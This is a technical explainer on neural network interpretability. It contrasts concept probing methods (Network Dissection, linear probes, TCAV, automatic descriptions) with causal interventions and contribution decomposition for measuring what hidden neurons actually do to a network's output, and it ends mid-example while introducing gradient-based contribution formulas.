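# How hidden neurons drive a network's output: causal decomposition compared with concept probing

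## What is the difference between what a neuron responds to and what it does?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network may correctly name the animal in a photograph, but people can't tell how it does so by reading those numbers. Interpretability researchers try to explain how, and many of them start from the hidden neuron, a single number that the network computes between input and output. One can study a hidden neuron by collecting the inputs that raise its value, or by measuring how its value affects the output. The two approaches can give very different pictures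 of the same neuron.

### The parts of a network

A network that classifies photographs receives each one as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that photograph. The next layer takes these activations as its input and repeats the procedure.

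The ReLU's kink at zero makes a neuron's influence on the output vary from input to input, because a later neuron whose sum is well below zero passes nothing on. If every neuron only multiplied and added, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and a change of a given size in a neuron would change the output by the same amount on every photograph.

Many image networks, including the widely studied ResNet-50, have convolutional layers. These layers apply each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image, so each filter produces a map of activations. Researchers call a filter applied this way a channel and often treat it as the unit of study.

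The last layer produces logits, the raw scores that a standard formula converts into probabilities. A classifier trained on the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection has a thousand logits, and a language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Some of the layers are feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which expand the list into a larger set of values, apply a nonlinear function to them, and project the result back to the original size. Researchers usually use "neurons" in a language model to mean the MLP activations, which are the values between the nonlinear function and the projection.

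A gradient is a rate of change. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises a logit by 0.02, the gradient of that logit with respect to that activation is 2. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, and several methods for explaining a network do the same calculation with respect to the activations.

### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscientists usually characterise a sensory neuron by its receptive field, the pattern of stimulation that drives it. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed how this can mislead. They trained an artificial network to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded images of simple geometrical shapes. Units inside the network developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of real neurons in the visual cortex. Most researchers took those neurons to be detectors of edges or bars, and nobody had connected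 their receptive fields with shading. Someone who recorded only what excited the network's units would have called them edge detectors and missed that the network was computing curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski therefore asked for a second description, the projective field, which covers the connections a neuron makes with neurons in later stages.

Later work on the retina widened the term "projective field" from a neuron's next connections to its effects on the final output. De Vries, Baccus and Meister (2011), in *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell*, use it to mean a neuron's effects, over space and time, on all the outputs of its circuit. Measuring these effects requires stimulating the neuron and recording what happens downstream. In *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, Asari and Meister stimulated single bipolar cells in the salamander retina while recording from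 a population of ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. The signal from one bipolar cell reached ganglion cells of many types, over surprisingly large distances, and the projection varied with the visual context. A cell's projective field can therefore change with the input, as a neuron's influence can in a network with ReLUs.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply both terms to artificial networks in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. (Baccus is an author here too.) In their account, the input sets a unit's activation through the receptive field, and the activation alters the output through the projective field. They call the composition of the two the unit's contribution. An activation reflects only the receptive-field stage, and it doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. A ReLU keeps activations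 at zero or above, but a contribution can be negative, so a highly active unit may be lowering the score. Their method, CODEC, then groups units by their contributions.

### Three units that detect stripes

Suppose a network has three hidden units, A, B and C, and one output, the logit for "zebra". Each unit has activation 1 when the image contains stripes and 0 when it does not. The output weights are 2, 0 and −1:

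zebra logit = 2 × A + 0 × B − 1 × C

On a striped image the logit is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. On a plain image it is 0.

| Unit | Activation with stripes | Activation without | Correlation with stripes | Output weight | Contribution on a striped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Units A, B and C have identical receptive fields, so anyone who labels them by their activations will correctly call each one a stripe detector. But A raises the logit, B has no effect on it, and C lowers it.

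Recording more activations and outputs would not help. The three activations always rise and fall together, so from these data one can learn only that the three weights add up to 1. Weights of 5, −7 and 3 would fit just as well. Here one could read the weights directly, but in a deep network a hidden neuron affects the output through thousands of other neurons, and no single weight gives its effect.

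A neuron's contribution also depends on the output. B has a weight of 0 for "zebra", but it might have a weight of 3 for "tiger" in the same network, in which case it would strongly affect the "tiger" logit while contributing nothing to the "zebra" logit.

### Interventions, baselines and effects

Separating the effects of A, B and C requires an intervention, which sets a neuron to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual. On a striped image, setting A to 0 and leaving B and C at 1 changes the logit from 1 to −1. Observation alone could not reveal this result because no ordinary image produces that combination of activations.

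In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe interventions in the notation of causal inference, where do(A = 0) means replacing the rule that normally computes A with a constant. A then no longer depends on the image, but it still affects everything computed from it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) also treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph, and the neurons between input and output as mediators, the intermediate nodes through which a cause has its effect. Researchers have an unusual advantage here because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, they know the causal model exactly, down to each parameter, and can set or read any value in it. However, the parameters have no obvious meaning.

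An effect is measured relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or activation. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the causal effect of an input feature only relative to a stated baseline value. With a baseline of 0, the activation on a plain image, the stripe units contribute 2, 0 and −1. If half of all images have stripes and the baseline is the average activation of 0.5, they contribute 1, 0 and −0.5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first compares the striped image with a plain image and the second compares it with the average, so a contribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

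The total effect of changing a neuron is the change in output when the consequences spread along every path. In symbols, for a change in neuron Z from z to z′ and an output Y on a fixed input, it is

TE = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z)).

Switching A from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1 − 1 = −2. (The sign flips because removal takes away a contribution of +2.)

A neuron's direct effect is the change it causes in the output without going through later neurons. We find it by changing the neuron while holding all the others at their original values. For A, the direct effect is also −2, because there are no later neurons between it and the output.

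With a later unit in the network, the direct and total effects of removing A can differ. Suppose a later unit D receives the stripe signal by a separate route, subtracts A's activation from it, applies a ReLU, and has an output weight of 2. On a striped image, D computes 1 − 1 = 0 and the logit is still 1. Setting A to 0 raises D to 1, which adds 2 to the logit and exactly offsets the loss. The direct effect of removing A is −2, but the total effect is zero. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern self-repair. They also describe erasure, in which the later unit cancels whatever the earlier one adds. If D copied A and had an output weight of −2, removing A would again have a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of zero. They devised toy models of both patterns after finding similar behaviour among the layers of a real language model.

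A neuron has a direct path to the output only if the network's architecture provides one. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running sum from which the logits are computed, so a neuron at the final token position has a direct path. In a plain stack of layers, a neuron near the input has no such path, so its direct effect is zero even if its total effect is large.

"Direct effect" and "indirect effect" have a different meaning in mediation analysis, where the cause is a change in the input and the neuron is something that change may pass through. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in language models, uses "direct effect" for the part of an input change's effect that bypasses the neuron and "indirect effect" for the part that passes through it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines its effects for a change that intermediate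 neurons mediate. In the original three-unit example, replacing a striped image with a plain one lowers the logit by 1. Relative to A, the direct effect in this sense is +1, because the logit rises to 2 if A is held at 1 while C drops out, and the indirect effect is −2. McGrath and colleagues would report that −2 as A's own direct effect.

### Predicting and changing behaviour

Suppose someone wants to stop the three-unit network from classing striped sofas as zebras. A search for stripe detectors finds all three units. Removing A corrects the mistake, removing B has no effect, and removing C makes the mistake worse by raising the zebra logit from 1 to 2. Knowing that a unit detects stripes is also not enough to predict whether more activity in it will raise or lower the zebra score.

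In real language models too, what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron does. The usual automated way to describe a neuron is to have a language model summarise the texts that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such summaries with two kinds of output-side description, based on either the tokens that a neuron's outgoing weights favour or the tokens whose logits change most when one amplifies the neuron. The study included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. In one test, a language model used only the description to write sentences that should activate the neuron and sentences that should not. The summaries passed for 85.6 per cent of the Llama neurons, against 71.2 and 74 per cent for the two output-side methods. The ranking reversed in the other test, where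 the researchers amplified the neuron, let the model write, and had a judge model pick which of three batches of text matched the description. One unit in the study was active on sentences about business competition but promoted the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the units that respond to certain tokens are often not the units that make the model produce them. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's activations, so their result applies to neurons only by analogy. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its outgoing weights promote most. A high input score means that the feature is also most active on those tokens, and a high output score means that amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce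 them. In Google's Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature was active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but strongly amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a late feature with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

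Choosing features by output score improves steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement. Part of their evidence is a count of how often the steered text contains the same 20 tokens that define the output score, which favours the method. AxBench, a benchmark that other researchers built, is a fairer test. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the selected features scored 0.546, nearly three times the 0.191 that AxBench's creators had published for sparse autoencoders. But Arad and colleagues' run without selection scored 0.293, and at layer 31 selection raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives evidence from several steering methods and tasks that picking the features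 whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to find those that will change it.

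## How do concept-matching methods label a neuron, and does a match show that the network uses it?

Many labels for real neurons come from concept probing, the kind of search used to look for stripe detectors in the toy zebra network. Researchers record the network's activations on inputs that people have labelled, then look for activations that match the labels. Network Dissection compares single channels with regions of an image. Probes use the activations of a whole layer or a small set of neurons, and concept activation vectors are directions across a layer. Other methods have a language model write the label. Of these methods, only testing with concept activation vectors measures anything about the output, which it does in its second stage.

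### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores each channel of a convolutional network on how well it marks out the parts of an image that show a given concept. The researchers assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show exactly which part of a photograph is a dog, for example.

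For each channel, they run every image through the network and record the activation map. They then pick a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of the channel's values exceed, across all positions and images. Activation maps are coarser than photographs, so they enlarge each map to the size of the labels and keep the area where it reaches the threshold. Call this area M(x) for image x, and call the area that people have labelled with the concept L(x). The score is the intersection over union,

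IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant category. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept that scores highest.

Suppose a channel's areas cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 6,000, and 500 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 6,000 − 500 = 6,500, so the score is 500 / 6,500, or about 0.077. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the channel counts as a dog detector, although half of its area lies outside dogs and it misses eleven-twelfths of the dog pixels. Such a low cut-off makes more sense given the threshold, which lets a channel mark only about one position in 200, too few to cover much of a common concept. When Bau and colleagues tried other cut-offs, the number of detectors changed but the ranking of the networks did not.

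Human raters also checked the labels. They saw the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones. Broden had too few words for the simple patterns found there, and the method can only produce labels that are in its dataset.

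Bau and colleagues also rotated the 256 channels of that last layer at random, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. This is good evidence that the original channels are special, since an arbitrary mixture matches fewer concepts. But the experiment also bears on whether the network uses what the labels describe, because the next layer could undo the rotation and leave every prediction unchanged despite the drop in matched concepts.

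Network Dissection measures where a channel is active but does not compute the channel's effect on a decision. Quartz went further than the method does in 2017, reporting that the work pointed to a possible way of interpreting why a network makes one decision over another, such as why a self-driving car swerved off the road.

### Linear and sparse probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. To test for parts of speech, for example, they run labelled sentences through a language model, record the activation vector h for each word, and train the probe to predict "noun" or "verb" from h. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per label and converts the sums to probabilities, softmax(Ah + b). A sparse probe does the same with only a handful of neurons, so its success suggests where the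 information is. The accuracy of either probe on words left out of training measures how well a classifier of that type can predict the label from those activations.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe can learn more than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to check this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. The tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

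On ELMo, a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 points of memorisation. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks more grammatical. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on accuracy, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

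*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind the random-tag control, that randomness keeps the control labels out of the representation. If the activations identify the word, they also contain everything needed to look up its tag. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

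Researchers still use control tasks on current models, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probe performance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 0.9997, while their controls stayed within 0.002 of chance. Such a result shows that the activations encode the property, but the later layers may not use it.

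### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. Its first stage is a linear probe. The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, records a layer's activations on both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.

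The second stage brings in the output. For each image x of a class, such as zebra, one takes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations h and multiplies it by v:

S(x) = ∇ₕ logit(x) · v.

A positive value means that a small step in the direction v would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive value, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. Repeating the procedure with vectors trained on random images tests whether the stripe vector does better than chance. The score is only partly correlational, because the gradient is a property of the network's own computation. But the direction v comes from a classifier trained without using the network's output.

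That direction can be the wrong one, as Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) explain in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They distinguish between the direction that best reads a concept from a layer and the direction along which the network writes it. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the concept adds α to the first only, while irrelevant background adds β to both. The activations are (α + β, β). A detector must subtract the second neuron from the first to recover α, so the reading direction is (1, −1). The writing direction is (1, 0), because the concept changes only the first neuron.

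Now suppose the class logit is the sum of the two neurons. A step along the reading direction changes the logit by 1 − 1 = 0, so a gradient test with that vector would show no influence from the concept, even though raising α by 1 raises the logit by 1. The example also shows that a neuron can have a large probe weight without being affected by the concept. The detector gives the second neuron a weight of −1, equal in size to the first neuron's, although the concept has no effect on the second neuron.

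Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the writing direction from the covariance between the activations and the detector's output. To test influence, they use RCAV, a relative of TCAV that moves the activations along a chosen direction, measures the change in the class probability, and compares it with the changes that random directions produce. They use the writing direction for this step, following earlier work by Pahde and colleagues.

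Correlations in the test images can also inflate a concept's score. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained an image network, VGG-16, to classify skin lesions from photographs that never contained an artificial microscope-lens mark. They then tested it on sets of images in which the mark's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had no chance to learn the mark as a shortcut, yet the linear probe's score for it rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12 per cent of the total importance shared among 18 concepts and classes. Two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high and fluctuated. The researchers' own method, which divides a layer's variance among all the concepts at once, gave the mark less than 1 per cent.

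The target score in this experiment is zero because the network hasn't learned to rely on rings. A ring in a photograph could still shift the logits of a network trained without rings, so a nonzero score isn't always wrong about cause and effect. But the probe's score changed with the mix of test images while the network stayed the same, which shouldn't happen with a measure of what a network does.

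### Descriptions written by a language model

Automatic description, unlike the methods so far, does not need a list of concepts in advance. For a neuron in a language model, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, pick the passages that activate the neuron most, and mark the active tokens. They then ask another language model to describe in a sentence what the marked tokens have in common. To grade the description, they give it to a model that has not seen the neuron's activations, have that model predict the activation on each token of some new text, and correlate the predictions with the real activations. For image networks, a model trained on both pictures and captions can pick the words that best fit the images that activate a unit most.

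A good grade means that the description predicts when the neuron is active. Neither step uses the network's output, so these summaries unsurprisingly did worst in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification test. The choice of examples also matters, because someone who looks only at the most activating inputs will describe what those inputs contain and have trouble noticing what they all lack.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

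*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neuron can encode the absence of a concept. By the paper's definition, it does so in a given image if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. One positive and one negative connection are enough to produce such a neuron. To help recognise an Irish setter, for instance, a neuron might receive a positive input from a detector of setter features and a negative input from a detector of other breeds' snouts. Its most activating images would all be setters, and its label would be "setter".

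To find out how common this is, the researchers took each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, selected the 100 images that activated it most, and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or taken from the images that activated the channel or neuron least. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. A vision transformer showed the same order but a much weaker effect, with averages of −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

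An extension of Network Dissection allows labels with the word NOT in them, but it doesn't catch these cases. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concept that such a label excluded, the activation in VGG19 was 2.51, against 2.53 for a random patch on the same channels. The NOT in these labels means that the channel's active areas and the concept's areas don't overlap in the dataset, which is also true of a channel on which the concept has no effect.

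Overlooking absences can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch, a bias that exists in real data. They then applied a standard correction, which penalises the network for basing its "benign" output on the patch. The corrected network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions, but only 17 per cent when the malignant images also had patches, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that too raised the figure to 43 per cent, a large improvement but still a poor result.

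### Are the most selective units the most important?

Patches in a corner show what drives a neuron. To find out whether the label predicts the neuron's effect on the output, one has to change the neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for a simple kind of label, the class to which a unit responds. They gave every unit a selectivity index,

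selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest has an index of 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose on test images.

If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing units with a higher selectivity index would do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between index and damage was 0.095, barely distinguishable from no relation. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels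 again did no more damage than removing others. Results were similar when the index was replaced with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries a little information about many classes.

The experiment started a dispute about what removing units can show. One difficulty is that Morcos and colleagues measured loss over all classes together. On a test with a thousand equally common classes, removing a unit could eliminate accuracy on one class but lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Their measure would rate that unit as unimportant even though it is essential for that class.

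Redundancy is another difficulty, because a network that loses one of two similar units can still use the other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding when they removed single units, but that their results from removing many at once suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial. The kind of selectivity may also matter. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler features, and Ukita later found that removing units tuned to edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing untuned ones.

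Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a more basic objection. Removing a unit from a trained network disturbs a system that has adjusted to having that unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity, and compared networks with more and less of it. They concluded that selectivity was harmful. In later work they found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruption of the images but less robust to deliberate attacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the data, so a unit may help a network to learn and be dispensable afterwards.

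All of these networks are small or old by current standards, so the correlations shouldn't be read as estimates for a modern one. The reasons for the disagreement still apply, because whether a label predicts importance depends on which output one measures and what else one removes at the same time.

### Removing what a probe has found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on probes for language models in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property to predict words, erasing that property from its activations should make the predictions worse. They erased properties from BERT's last layer with an algorithm called INLP (iterative nullspace projection). INLP trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions the probe relies on from the activations, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe does better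 than guessing the most common label.

Deleting any directions may do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. This was high because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
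|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech matters to BERT's word predictions, since deleting it did far more harm than deleting random directions. A probe could find phrase boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent from always guessing the more common answer, but BERT predicted words slightly better with that information deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to BERT's predictions (absolute value below 0.1, p = 0.87).

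Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and some rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The grammatical relations took up 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting almost any set that large severely damages performance, as the random control confirms. Phrase boundaries also have some effect. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in most of BERT's training, deleting phrase ends lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. They also suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer require them by the last.

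*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP, the original deletion algorithm, with two more precise ways of removing a property. With INLP, random deletions did more damage than the targeted one in two cases out of three, which under the original rule would mean no evidence of use. This never happened with the newer methods. The results therefore still support amnesic probing, but a finding that a model doesn't use some property may depend on the deletion method.

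In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined the question for individual neurons. By "neurons" they mean the 768 entries in a word's representation in a multilingual version of BERT, not the MLP activations. They ranked these neurons for properties such as tense and gender in three ways. Two rankings came from probes, one linear and one that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third used no probe and sorted the neurons by how much their average value differed between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

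They then shifted the activations of a word's top-ranked neurons from the average for one tense towards the average for the other and checked what the model predicted. Changing "makes" to "made" counted as a success, but changing it to "prepared" did not, because that also changed the verb. The bell-curve probe had generally been the most accurate at reading properties from a few neurons, but its ranking was the worst for changing those properties. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, its ranking succeeded 16 per cent of the time with 140 neurons, compared with 23 per cent for the linear probe's ranking with 150 and 40 per cent for the ranking by averages with 80.

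That last figure overstates how well the ranking by averages works, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference that the ranking sorts by, so its top neurons also receive the largest push. The comparison between the two probes doesn't have this flaw, and it shows that a probe can predict a property more accurately yet be worse for choosing which neurons to modify to change that property. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this partly to the bell-curve probe's lower selectivity, as measured by Hewitt and Liang's method, which means that some of its accuracy came from memorising words.

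Still, a match was worth something. Neurons at the top of each ranking always changed the output more than random ones, and neurons at the bottom had no effect at all. The researchers conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap without being the same. (Melander and colleagues make a related comparison for groups of neurons, which they form once from activations and once from contributions.)

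Their results also show that an intervention can easily miss an effect. Shifting the values of 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer succeeded 37 per cent of the time, but setting the same neurons to zero never succeeded and raised the error rate to only 1 per cent. Someone who had only set them to zero would have concluded that the model didn't use them.

### Decodable but unused, used but hard to decode

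Most of this evidence concerns information that a probe can find but the network doesn't need. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in the other direction as well. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a plain background, with one to ten shapes per image, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes its answer from that token.

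Their intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In one example, the first image contains shapes A and B, and the second contains only A. If A's token describes only A, copying it from the first run into the second should change nothing, since A is the same in both images. Copying it in the early layers changed nothing. In the middle layers, however, the copy raised the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy lowered it from 2 to 1, so A's token evidently contained information about the total.

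In those middle layers, linear probes could recover the count only poorly from the tokens of the shapes. In the last layers, their accuracy on the same tokens passed 90 per cent, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

| | Middle layers | Last layers |
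|---|---|---|
| Tokens of shapes: can a probe read the count? | Poorly | Over 90% |
| Tokens of shapes: does copying change the answer? | Yes | No |
| CLS token: can a probe read the count? | Over 90% | Yes |
| CLS token: does copying change the answer? | No | Yes |

The architecture accounts for part of this. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so information in the other tokens cannot affect the output after the last exchange between tokens, even if a probe can find it. Huang and Chang suggest that copying a CLS token in the middle layers may have no effect because later layers keep writing to it. The middle-layer shape tokens are more surprising, but the two tests differed in difficulty. The probe had to name one count out of ten, while the copied token only had to shift the answer between neighbouring numbers. This explanation fits further trials in which a token from an image of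 three shapes could change an answer of 1 to 2 but never to the correct 3. A faint or garbled trace of the count may therefore influence the network even when a linear probe cannot read the count from it.

The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but the experiment used only one network and one artificial task, and it swapped whole tokens rather than single neurons.

A probe and an intervention can also give consistent results. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read the number of black stones from the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing the representations of three stones with background noise then lowered the model's count by exactly three every time. This shows that the model counts from the patches that represent the stones. The paper also takes it as proof that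 the features found by the probe are the true inputs to counting, but that claim is too strong, because replacing a stone's representation erases everything about the stone, including its colour and position. Changing only the direction that the probe found could settle whether the model uses that direction.

### Why researchers still use probes

One reason to use concept matching is that it takes less computation. Network Dissection scores every channel with a single pass through the network per image. Switching channels off one at a time takes a separate pass for each, so a layer of 512 channels and 10,000 images needs more than five million passes instead of 10,000. Antverg and Belinkov's ranking by averages takes even less computation once the activations have been collected, since it requires only averaging and sorting. A method that takes little computation and is right more often than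 chance is a sensible way to decide where to intervene.

Probing also tells the experimenter what to intervene on. Amnesic probing needs a probe before it can erase anything, and Elazar and colleagues present it as an extension of probing for this reason. If no probe can find a property, there is nothing for the procedure to remove. (Given how the middle-layer tokens of the counting network behaved, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence than it sounds.)

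A unit's contribution to the output doesn't show what the unit responds to. In the zebra network, we can't learn from unit A's contribution of +2 that A responds to stripes, and without knowing that, we can't predict what A will do on a striped sofa. Huang and Chang make the same point about their own interventions. Copying a token can show that it influences the answer, but not whether it does so by carrying a reliable count or by passing on some intermediate signal. Doumanoglou and colleagues combine information about meaning and effect. To map how much a concept contributes to a decision, they multiply the concept's strength at each place in the image, which comes from the reading direction, by its effect on the class, which comes from the writing direction.

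Another way to combine probing with intervention is to train the probe on the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with activations from language models as they write out their reasoning. Patching in some of these activations recovers the right answer, and the probe learns to predict which ones. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore adds a control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, that shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

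## How is a neuron's contribution calculated from gradients?

Estimating neurons' contributions from gradients is much faster than switching neurons off one at a time. One forward pass computes the activations and the output, and one backward pass, as in training, computes the gradient of the output with respect to every neuron in the layer. The simplest method multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient. This estimate can be badly wrong when the neuron's effect on the output changes between a baseline and the actual input, so other methods add up gradients along a path from one to the other. A hidden layer allows more than one such path, and different paths can give the same neuron different contributions.

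In the formulas below, x is the input, hⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the chosen layer, and y is the output score. A prime marks a baseline value, so hⱼ′ is the neuron's activation when the network receives the baseline input x′.

### Activation times gradient

If a neuron's activation is 3 above its baseline and its gradient is 2, a first guess at its contribution is 6. In symbols,

cⱼ = (hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∂y/∂hⱼ,

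where ∂y/∂hⱼ is the gradient at the actual input. Melander and colleagues call this ActGrad and usually set the baseline activation to zero. For the three stripe detectors in the zebra network, the gradients are simply the output weights, so the formula gives 2, 0 and −1. It is exact whenever everything after the layer is linear.

Two small logic gates show what can happen otherwise. Each has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, both with a baseline of 0 and an activation of 1.

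The OR gate needs only one active neuron. Its output is

y = s − ReLU(s − 1), where s = h₁ + h₂.

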